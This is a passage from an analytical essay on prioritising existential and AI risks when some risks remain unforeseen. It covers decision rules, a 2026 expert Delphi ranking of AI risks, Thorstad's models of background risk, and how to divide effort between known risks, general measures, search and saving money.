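Critics have attacked most steps of the argument. Greaves and MacAskill see no fundamental difference between not having thought of an outcome and being unsure whether it will happen, and think people can make trade-offs in both cases. DiGiovanni answers that people can at least describe the outcomes they are unsure about. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen suggest relying on rules of thumb. DiGiovanni replies that somebody has to show why a given rule would lead to better total consequences. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* objects to comparing the world's total expected welfare, and would begin instead with the reasons for and against particular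 actions.

The most damaging reply, made in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, is that it is unclear when a coarse understanding stops being good enough. It sometimes is good enough, since people choose sensibly in everyday life without foreseeing everything. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on how wide a range for x counts as plausible. With a range of −400 to +200, deploying the particles is worth between 20 and 80 and clearly beats not deploying them. Choosing the wider range instead also takes judgement.

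The argument is therefore most convincing when applied to total consequences until the end of time, where almost any range could be defended. It is weaker for someone who wants to avoid a catastrophe in the next few decades, because the chains of cause and effect are shorter and evidence arrives sooner. Even if the argument succeeds, it removes only the impartial reasons for acting. As DiGiovanni says, people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that do not depend on a sum over the whole future.

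### Three rules for one decision

People who can't agree on x still have to decide whether to deploy the particles. Suppose they can also run a limited trial, with a value of 30 if it works and -5 if it causes smog, and that its unforeseen effects are a tenth as large as those of full deployment. The trial's expected value is 20 + 0.01x. The table compares the three options for different values of x.

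| Average value of unforeseen effects (x) | Full deployment | Limited trial | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| −300 | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| −1,000 | −40 | 10 | 0 |
| −3,000 | −240 | −10 | 0 |

Someone who maximises expected value has to give each row a probability. If the four rows are equally likely, the average x is −1,075 and the trial has the highest expected value, about 9. If the probabilities are 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the average x is −200 and full deployment has the highest, 40. This rule uses all the available information, but the answer depends heavily on probabilities that people may have little basis for choosing.

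A strict precautionary rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means no deployment, even if unforeseen effects were impossible, because the known risk of smog is enough to exclude the other two options. The rule gives a clear answer only because the table counts no deployment as zero, but climate change could also bring an unforeseen disaster under that option. Once each option has a catch-all that includes something terrible, the worst cases are all about equally bad, and the rule no longer favours any option. Milder versions, which require stronger evidence before an irreversible step, avoid this problem and would probably favour a trial that people can stop.

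Robust decision-making looks for an option that does tolerably well under many different assumptions. One version measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each row, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 240 for full deployment, 60 for no deployment and 40 for the trial, so the rule picks the trial without anyone assigning probabilities to the rows. The result still depends on which rows are included. If people took values of x below −8,000 seriously, the trial's largest shortfall would exceed 60 and the rule would pick no deployment.

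Robust methods also help find the point at which a decision changes. Steele and Stefánsson describe computer tools that run a model under up to millions of combinations of assumptions and group the results into a few scenarios that people can think about. In this example, simple algebra is enough. Full deployment beats the trial when x is above about −444, and the trial beats no deployment when x is above −2,000. People who disagree about the exact value of x may still agree on which side of −444 it lies, which is enough to choose between full deployment and the trial.

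The case for the trial depends on its unforeseen effects being small in proportion to its size. Like the early gas experiments, a small trial could fail to reveal a danger that appears only above some critical quantity, and its success might encourage people to go ahead at full scale. Before relying on a trial, people should ask which kinds of effect would appear only at full scale.

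## Ranking known risks when others remain unforeseen

A group that has listed its risks and given the catch-all a probability still has to decide which risks come first. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rank AI risks. Their list was unusually broad but had no catch-all, so it is a good case for examining which parts of a ranking change when unforeseen risks are considered.

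### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks taken from the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

Experts from 37 countries gave their first answers in September 2025, each rating only the risks they had expertise in. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. In October and November they saw the whole group's ratings and anonymous comments, and could then change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

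The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
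| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, up to extinction | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

A loss of $50 billion fits none of the levels. The researchers first set the threshold for a financial catastrophe at $10 billion, but they raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. This left a gap below the new threshold.

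The experts answered for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts, which the researchers deliberately left unspecified. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
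|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, an AI system's own goals or accident. "Competitive dynamics" are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

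The study is stronger evidence that experts worry about these risks than it is for their order. The averages are within 0.05 of each other, and the intervals overlap heavily. Average severity is also a poor guide to expected harm, because it counts every step on the scale as equal. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. Yet the first costs at most $100 million, while the second costs at least $50 billion on average. Someone setting long-run priorities should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe. Ranking these five risks by that chance moves competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth.

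The effect of mitigations may be a poor guide to where work would help most. In the experts' estimates, mitigations more than halve the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a large risk has more room to fall, and that experts may have counted work already under way. The researchers also did not ask what any measure would cost.

### Why forecasters give lower figures

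Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those forecasters used a stricter definition of catastrophe, with a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. If disasters become about four times less likely with each tenfold increase in deaths, the stricter threshold alone would turn 21.5% into about 0.35%. To reach 0.01%, disasters would have to become 14 times less likely with each tenfold increase. The figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, especially as the MIT experts could also count a $100 billion loss with no deaths as a catastrophe.

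The experts may still have been too worried. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The MIT experts answered only about their own subjects, and some had nominated themselves. If they all exaggerated equally, their ranking would not change. But most of the 34 people who rated environmental harm were not among the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities, and there is no reason to expect both groups to exaggerate equally.

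Vasco Grilo raises a different doubt in a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the study's authors. He asks how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may have become associated with dangers that would exist without it. People who work on AI need to know how much risk AI adds, and the study does not separate that from the risk that would exist anyway.

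### What the study had no place for

The researchers chose the 24 categories partly to cover the full range of AI risks. But an expert whose greatest fear was something nobody had described had no way to report it. Even when asked to name their top three concerns, the experts had to pick from the same 24. The results therefore don't show how experts would weigh the listed risks against any others.

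AI welfare was on the list of risks, but none of the ten kinds of harm could happen to an AI system. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which several found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures and warn readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounts to nothing, but thought that if AI systems can suffer, they might suffer far more than all factory-farmed animals ever have. On a scale that stops at "catastrophic", that view looks almost the same as thinking the risk doesn't matter. Anyone who adds an unusual risk to a list should also check that the scale can measure it.

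The top level is also a problem for familiar risks, because it covers everything from a million deaths to extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two risks with the same 20% chance of reaching the top level could differ enormously in how often they would end humanity's prospects, so the ranking can't show which risks are existential.

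The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Experts seem to have handled this overlap differently. One gave lack of transparency a low rating because its harms come under other risks, while others blamed it for deaths in healthcare and aviation. An average of such answers combines some that count the shared harms with some that leave them out.

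For the same reason, readers can't add the table's five chances of catastrophe to get the chance that at least one of the five risks leads to catastrophe. The five sum to 89.9%, but the combined chance would be that high only if no two risks ever led to catastrophe in the same scenario. It could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities, if the other four led to catastrophe only in scenarios where dangerous capabilities did too. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined chance and warn against inferring that it is high.

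### How the categories decide the order

Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, observe that defining categories involves value choices that can have important effects on the ranking. The experts' top concerns show how large these effects can be. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality, meaning the breakdown of a shared picture of events (21.6%).

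The last two categories are similar enough that another team might have merged them. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts chose at least one, depending on how many chose both. The merged category would rank first unless more than three quarters of the people who chose one also chose the other. The headline result could therefore have been "AI damages public knowledge" even if every expert had given the same answers.

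Splitting a risk has the opposite effect. Saeri and colleagues note that the weapons and cyberattacks category covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone attackers with ordinary AI tools. Dividing its 21% chance of catastrophe equally among four risks that never coincided would give each a 5.25% chance, and all four would rank behind at least 17 other risks.

The researchers had good reason not to divide the risks further, since the experts' survey was already very long. But a risk's position in the ranking depends partly on how the risks were divided, so readers should not take it as a fact about the world. Morgan and colleagues recommend considering several ways of categorising risks and combining parts of each.

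### Where a catch-all would rank

Adding a catch-all for unforeseen risks to such a ranking would fix the omission, but its rank would depend on how finely the known risks are divided. In Ord's estimates, unforeseen man-made risks tie with engineered pandemics for second place, at 1 in 30 (about 3.3%). If someone split Ord's 10% for AI into four mechanisms at 2.5% each, unforeseen risks and engineered pandemics would tie for first. On a list with hundreds of tiny entries, a catch-all of almost any size would rank first.

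Suppose Ord's catch-all category, at 1 in 30, consists of 33 unrelated dangers, each with a probability of about 0.1%. None of them would rank above nuclear war, which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000. The category would then rank second only because nobody knows enough to divide it into separate risks.

This matters because people use rankings to decide what to work on. A programme against engineered pandemics might remove half of that risk, or 1.7 percentage points, because many of the scenarios share steps. An equally successful programme against one of the 33 unknown dangers would remove only 0.05 points, even if someone could identify it. Giving the catch-all a budget to match its rank would therefore be a mistake unless the money goes to measures that work against many of its dangers at once.

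The catch-all matters even if each danger in it is small, because the total risk from them affects how long humanity can expect to survive after dealing with the known risks, and so how much there is to gain from dealing with those.

### How lasting risk limits the gain

A simple model, which Ord set out and the philosopher David Thorstad develops in *High risk, low reward*, makes this precise. Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v now, has a chance of 1 − r of gaining v in the next century, and so on:

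v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

A measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and leaves later risk alone, raises the chance of getting through by f × r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because the larger risk leaves more to remove but also means there is less future to save, and these two effects cancel out.

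Thorstad uses this against people who believe both that extinction risk is very high, say 20% a century, and that reducing it has astronomical value. In the model, eliminating this century's risk entirely gains only v, the value of one more century. Comparing cuts of equal size in percentage points doesn't help their case, because removing a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

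Thorstad then makes the assumptions more generous by allowing later centuries to be worth more than this one, for example because more people will be alive. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |

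Reducing risk is worth much more if future centuries grow in value, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If all centuries were worth the same, even a measure that cut the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would gain only about 0.56 times the value of one century.

Someone with a list of risks can make the model more useful by separating what is on the list from what is not. Suppose a known risk k threatens humanity once, in this century, and unforeseen dangers then bring a risk u in every later century. Surviving the known risk is worth v/u, so cutting it by a fraction f gains

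f × k × v/u

| Unforeseen risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from cutting a one-off 10% risk by a fraction f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 30v | 3fv |
| 1 in 300 | 300v | 30fv |
| 1 in 3,000 | 3,000v | 300fv |

Ord's 1 in 30 covers only the next hundred years, so the first row assumes that the danger never lessens after that. On that assumption, halving a 10% risk from AI is worth one and a half extra centuries of human life, which is a lot by ordinary standards but far from astronomical.

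The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had described both effects in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), which shows that a higher probability of extinction can make people either more or less willing to pay to reduce it. Similarly, a homeowner facing a greater threat of bushfire has less reason to redecorate and more reason to clear the brush. Ng's *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018) argues that risks people can't control weaken the case for any sacrifice for the future, while risks they can reduce may strengthen it. In the formula, doubling k doubles the gain and doubling u halves it, so doubling both leaves the gain unchanged. This is why r cancels out in the simple model.

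### Whether the danger will pass

*High risk, low reward* concedes that the most promising reply to Thorstad's argument is that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. On this view, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries.

Thorstad finds that this works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century and eventually falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and only 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying every day. Someone who faces that risk for a weekend should spend heavily on safety, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the time left.

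A long dangerous period weakens the case for cutting a known risk less when the unforeseen risk is lower. Suppose unforeseen risk stays at 1 in 30 per century for two centuries and then falls to 1 in 3,000. Cutting a one-off 10% risk now would gain about 280fv. If unforeseen risk fell only after fifty centuries, the gain would still be about 58fv, nearly 20 times as much as if it never fell.

It is harder to say whether the risk will fall. Thorstad doubts three common reasons for expecting it to. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser give few details. One economic model predicts that richer societies will spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, when the largest risks come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it would not soon protect them from engineered diseases or hostile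 AI. Thorstad's argument has a large omission for anyone ranking AI risks, because it sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself could end the danger, for instance if one well-meaning system were given the power to manage every other risk.

Any argument that the danger from advanced AI will pass also has to cover risks that nobody has foreseen, because dealing with every known risk might not reduce the danger from those.

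*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, says that some dangers come only once. If superintelligent AI turns out to be impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, the risk need not return. Each unforeseen invention could also pose a one-time risk, but a steady supply of such inventions would keep the total risk high. If AI compresses centuries of research into decades, the supply of dangerous inventions might run out much sooner.

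The reply's better argument is about uncertainty over the extinction rate. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which implies a less than 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% per year, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives 18%. Averaging the rates first would give 0.4%.

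The same holds for unforeseen risk. If that risk is equally likely to be 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000 per century, cutting a one-off 10% risk gains about 150fv on average, nearly all of it from the 1 in 3,000 case. So a group that puts unforeseen risk at 1 in 30, but is not confident that it will stay there, should not use 3fv, which is the gain if it does.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement. The exact figure may not matter much, since even a 0.5% chance of surviving for a million centuries adds 5,000 centuries to humanity's expected survival time. But the smaller the probability, the more the case depends on acting on slim chances of enormous gains, which many people find hard to accept.

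### Which priorities change places

Unforeseen risk does not change the ranking of two one-off extinction risks. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth is worth three times as much as cutting a 3.3% risk by a tenth, however large the unforeseen risk is, because surviving either one leads to the same future. It also does not change how an extinction risk ranks against a permanent loss, such as a world government that makes every later century 5% worse, because a longer future raises the value of preventing either one by the same proportion.

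The level of unforeseen risk can determine whether reducing a known risk is worth more than helping people alive today. Suppose one programme would cut a one-off risk from 10% to 9.99%, and another would make this century 1% better, perhaps by reducing poverty or AI-enabled fraud. If v is the value of one century, the second programme is worth 0.01v. The first is worth 0.003v if unforeseen risk stays at 1 in 30 per century, and 0.03v if it stays at 1 in 300. Much of the MIT ranking concerns harm to people alive today, such as a disaster that kills two million people in 2029, which is just as bad for them however long humanity lasts.

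Lasting protection is worth more relative to one-off protection when unforeseen risk is lower. Suppose nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in every century, and a treaty could remove that risk permanently. Another project would reduce a one-off extinction risk from AI by one percentage point. If unforeseen dangers have a 1 in 30 chance of causing extinction each century, the treaty is worth three times as much as the AI project, because one of those dangers will probably end humanity before the treaty has done much good. If the chance is 1 in 3,000, the treaty is worth 300 times as much. A treaty that costs ten times as much as the AI project is therefore the better buy only at the lower level of unforeseen risk.

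High unforeseen risk also favours benefits that arrive early. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that advanced technology might create immense value in a short time, so a doomed civilisation could still achieve a great deal. People who expected this might prefer to speed up space development instead of working on safety. But faster development could bring unforeseen dangers sooner, so these people would need to be confident that the value would arrive before the dangers did.

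## Dividing effort between known risks, search and general preparation

A group that has ranked a list of risks still has to decide how to divide its budget. It can fund specific measures against listed risks, general measures that reduce many risks at once, or a search for risks missing from the list. It can also save some of the money for later. The simplest way to compare these options is to estimate how much risk each would remove for the same effort.

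### When a general measure removes more risk

Suppose a specific measure costs $1 million and cuts Ord's 10% risk from AI by 0.1% of itself. It removes

0.1% × 10% = 0.01 percentage points

A general measure at the same price is half as effective against any one risk, but it works against all of them, cutting each by 0.05% of itself. The entries in Ord's table other than unforeseen risks sum to 15.7%. If unforeseen risks add u, the general measure removes

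0.05% × (15.7% + u)

This is more than 0.01 points only if the total in brackets exceeds 20%, so u has to exceed 4.3%. Ord's 3.3% is a little below that, and the rough central estimate of 2% from earlier is further below. The table shows how the break-even point moves when each assumption is changed separately.

| Change | Break-even unforeseen risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| General measure cuts each risk by 0.04% of itself | 9.3% |
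| General measure cuts each risk by 0.06% of itself | 1.0% |
| General measure cuts each risk by 0.07% of itself | Zero: it is always better |
| AI risk is 15% | 9.3% |
| AI risk is 5% | Zero: it is always better |
| General measure works half as well on unforeseen risks | 8.6% |
| General measure does nothing about AI | 14.3% |

The amount of risk that the general measure removes depends far more on its effectiveness than on the probability of unforeseen risk. Ord thinks that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Tripling his figure for unforeseen risks would increase the amount removed by about a third, whereas tripling the measure's effectiveness would triple it. Nobody knows the effectiveness of any general measure to within a factor of three, so a group that has a rough figure for unforeseen risks should study the measures rather than refine that figure.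 *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that people who accept Ord's figures should perhaps shift somewhat towards broad work such as improving how institutions make decisions, but notes that the figures show how large the risks are and not how easily anyone can reduce them.

The break-even calculation also covers only one century, so it undervalues a general measure that lowers background risk permanently. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) implies that such a measure would also make reducing any other risk more valuable.

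General measures look even better when many things must all go right. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists eight problems that would remain even if developers could reliably make AI do what they intended, including misuse, AI welfare, gradual disempowerment and moral error. Most research agendas address one of them, but failure on any one could ruin the future. If each had an independent 80% chance of going well, the chance that all eight would is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Completely solving one problem would raise this to 21%, and so would a general measure that raised the chance of success on every problem by 2.5 percentage points.

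### What the general measures are

Proposals for general measures fall into five broad groups. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on decision-making and AI tools, while Pamlin and Armstrong recommend monitoring and global coordination against unknown risks.

| Measure | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better decision-making | Higher government salaries for experts in AI policy and information security | Reforms take years to affect decisions |
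| AI tools for reasoning | Assistants that check claims and arguments in real time | Leaders may ignore advice they dislike |
| Monitoring | Sensors and surveillance that detect unusual events early | Governments could use them against dissenters |
| Coordination | AI systems that broker and verify treaties | The same tools could help criminals or plotters collude |
| Resilience | Food stocks for a year without harvests | Stocks do nothing about a permanent dictatorship |

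The best evidence is for AI tools that help people reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests that the model succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that community notes, which users of the social network X write to add context to misleading posts, have worked better than earlier fact-checking because readers see the context next to the claim.

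These results are encouraging, but they concern ordinary people's beliefs about familiar subjects. When a minister has to respond to a danger that nobody described until last week, there may be few facts to cite. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that officials can already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty and ideological agreement. Such officials might not seek better advice even if it were available.

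There is at least good evidence that slow procedures delay responses to emergencies. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice. An agency that could shorten such delays would respond faster to many kinds of emergency, whether or not anyone had foreseen them. But this doesn't show that a given reform would reduce existential risk by 0.05% of its current level, or by any other amount.

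Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* partly answers the common objection that general measures, such as "improve decision-making", are too vague to fund. One of its proposals is an independent organisation that would test the character of AI systems, for example whether they are honest and refuse harmful requests, and hold developers to their own published standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why such standards could reduce several risks at once. A system that refuses to help with a power grab makes coups harder, one that doesn't flatter its users gives leaders better advice, and countries can make treaties about AI more easily if they know how each other's systems will behave.

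Tractability is a harder problem. Dickens thinks a pause in frontier AI development is the best response to the eight problems, but doubts that anyone can achieve one. A commenter on the essay also wants a pause, but works on inequality and concentrated power because one person can at least do something useful there. The break-even calculation multiplies a measure's effectiveness by its chance of success. If a pause would cut every risk by 5% but a campaign has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing it about, the campaign cuts every risk by 0.005% on average, a tenth of the figure in the example.

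People also disagree about whether some general measures should delay AI progress or bring it forward. Dickens wants to delay the most powerful AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour slowing the fastest period of progress, but one way they suggest is to start it earlier, so that the same progress takes longer and leaves more time to react. For instance, faster work on algorithms now would leave fewer easy improvements for AI researchers to make all at once later. If that reasoning is wrong, starting earlier makes nearly every AI risk arrive sooner.

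A measure that reduces some risks can increase others. Ord's 2% estimate for "other" man-made risks includes dystopias. Suppose global surveillance increased this risk by 0.25% of its current size but reduced every other risk by 0.05%. With Ord's estimate of 3.3% for unforeseen risks, surveillance would remove 0.0085 percentage points of risk and add 0.005, so the net gain would be about a third of what the specific measure achieves. Anyone who proposes a general measure should therefore say which listed risks it would increase.

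### Whether search should come first

*What percentage of things that could kill us all are other*, an EA Forum essay, uses a game to argue that searching for new risks deserves most of the early effort. The game has 100 possible extinction events, sorted into categories, some of them hidden. On each turn, an unlucky dice roll can trigger one of the remaining events at random. A player who survives can eliminate a known category in one turn, however many events it contains. Uncovering a hidden category takes two turns, and eliminating it takes one more. The essay concludes that the player should uncover hidden categories first, in case they are large.

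That doesn't follow from the rules. Suppose a known category contains k events and a hidden one contains s on average. If the player deals with the known category first, the s hidden events stay dangerous for one extra turn. If the player deals with the hidden category first, the k known events stay dangerous for three extra turns. Search should therefore come first only if s is greater than 3k, which means

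s/3 > k

A known category of five pandemics should wait only if the hidden categories average more than 15 events each.

The essay's own illustration goes against its conclusion. In it, there are 82 hidden categories of one event each, and winning takes 264 turns, 164 of which (62%) are spent uncovering categories. (This total seems to allow a turn for each of the 18 known events. One turn eliminates a whole category, so the total would be lower if any known category held more than one event.) The 62% is the share of a complete game spent on search, which doesn't determine when to search. Each hidden category takes three turns and removes one event, while a known category removes at least one event per turn, so the player should eliminate every known category before uncovering anything.

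The answer reverses if the hidden events belong to a few large categories. If each known category contains three events, search comes first when the hidden categories average more than nine events each. With 82 hidden events, this requires nine or fewer hidden categories.

Variation in size also favours search, because a player who uncovers a small category can leave it for later. Suppose 90% of hidden categories contain one event and 10% contain 31, so the average is four. Eliminating everything removes 4/3, or about 1.33 events per turn. A player who eliminates only the large categories removes 0.1 × 31 = 3.1 events for each category uncovered, and uses two turns plus a 10% chance of a third:

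3.1 / 2.1 ≈ 1.48 events per turn

The small categories can wait, because eliminating one removes only one event per turn. But even if skipping them took no further turns, search could remove at most s/2 events per turn, one and a half times as many as it would by eliminating everything.

Search does better outside the game, where dealing with a risk usually takes far more work than noticing it. If elimination took 20 turns instead of one, a hidden category would take 22 turns in all, so it would only have to be 10% larger than a known one to come first. Suppose unforeseen risks total 2% and consist of ten equal dangers of 0.2% each. Measured in percentage points removed per turn, the order would be:

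- AI: 10/20 = 0.5
- engineered pandemics: 3.3/20 = 0.17
- search, then elimination: 0.2/22 = 0.009
- nuclear war: 0.1/20 = 0.005

On these figures, search has a much lower return than work on the largest known risks but a higher return than work on nuclear war. If only one in ten attempts to uncover a danger succeeded, search would take an average of 20 turns to find one, and its return would fall to 0.2/40 = 0.005, the same as for work on nuclear war.

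The essay argues that adding new hidden risks during the game would make exploration even more valuable. That applies to searching throughout the game, but not to doing all the searching at the start, because a player can't uncover a danger that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Real organisations also don't have to take turns. A few people can search while many others work on AI safety, so the comparison is more useful for deciding how many people to assign to each.

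### What can wait for better AI

Some of this work may be unnecessary because later AI systems will do it better. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery, where searching for candidates by hand has limited value if AI will soon search much faster. They would prepare now for a challenge if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

- Will it arrive before AI can help people deal with it?
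- Will some of the opportunities to deal with it close before then?

A human power grab could come early, because people could use only moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company, and would then control the more capable AI that came later. Problems with space governance could come late, but countries may agree on new rules for space by about 2027, and the last major treaty has lasted nearly 60 years. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but the winner of a race would no longer have a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nanotechnology can mostly wait, but would still want a few people to become experts in it.

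We can answer these questions for kinds of unforeseen risk, though not for a particular one. A danger that already exists, such as an unrecognised failure in current AI systems, could do harm tomorrow, so we shouldn't delay looking for it. A danger that depends on a distant invention will probably arrive after AI has begun to speed up research. That AI might help find the danger, but only if AI becomes good at recognising dangers before it becomes good at creating them. Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, which is a reason to worry about dangers that people would recognise only after a conceptual advance.

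Most work on preparing to respond to surprises shouldn't be put off. Training officials, building trust in AI advice and negotiating agreements all take years, and faster computers may not shorten them much. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* makes a similar point about monitoring and defences against biological threats, where the speed of progress depends on work other than thinking.

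*Which questions can't we punt*, an essay by three AI strategy researchers, recommends postponing more than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. It recommends concentrating on the period before AI makes humanity's capacity for strategic research 100 times greater. Its guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Questions about later periods should wait unless there is an active reason to work on them now. The essay still recommends a small investment in questions that can wait, in case the judgement about timing is wrong. One of the questions it recommends working on now is whether people are missing any early challenges, so even this stricter policy leaves room for search.

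In a comment on the essay, Ord shows that uncertainty about later help weakens the case for postponement. Suppose there is a probability q that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, in time for it to matter. Work done today then keeps a little over

1 − q

of its original value. At 50%, work today is worth half as much, and at 90% a tenth as much. Since the best project on one subject is often more than twice as good as the best on another, a 50% chance of later help shouldn't rule anything out. Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90% confident. Outside researchers may not have access to the best systems, the work may be necessary earlier than expected, and AI could become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy.

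One of the essay's writers replied that more than 90% is sometimes reasonable. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. The writer added that work done now matters mainly in futures where AI help doesn't come in time, so people should ask how much they could achieve in those futures. That seems right, and it affects how to do the work as well as whether to do it. Someone preparing for unforeseen risks now should plan for officials who have to manage without superhuman advice.

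A figure above 90% is hard to defend for unforeseen risks as a whole, because nobody can check when they will arrive. But q can easily matter more than the probability given to the catch-all. If later AI has a 50% chance of making the general measure in the break-even example redundant, the amount of risk the measure removes falls by half. Even raising the estimate of unforeseen risk from 2% to 7% would then restore only about a quarter of the loss.

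### Money in reserve

Another way to prepare for unknown risks is to save money. Dickens has suggested a long-term fund that would invest its money and spend it only when the chance of catastrophe becomes high enough. Ord makes the best argument for this in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. People see distant dangers poorly, so someone who works on one now may choose the wrong danger, the wrong approach, or a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. Money, political influence and advocates keep more of their value because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter.

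When Ord wrote, the median forecast for human-level AI in a survey of experts was 2040. Much less time may be left now, which weakens the argument for delaying specific research. The argument still applies to unforeseen risks, because nobody can do specific research on them.

A simple model shows when saving makes sense. Count the benefit of a dollar spent today as 1. If the group waits, there is a probability p that a new risk appears on which a dollar does r times as much good. Otherwise the group spends the money on its original projects, late, and gets only a fraction d of the benefit. Waiting is better when

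p × r + (1 − p) × d > 1

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a new risk, and a dollar held back for it would keep 80% of its benefit if spent later on the original opportunity (d = 0.8). To break even, that dollar has to do 1.8 times as much good against the new risk as it would do if spent on the original opportunity now. It has to do three times as much if delay halves the benefit, and five times as much if the original opportunity closes.

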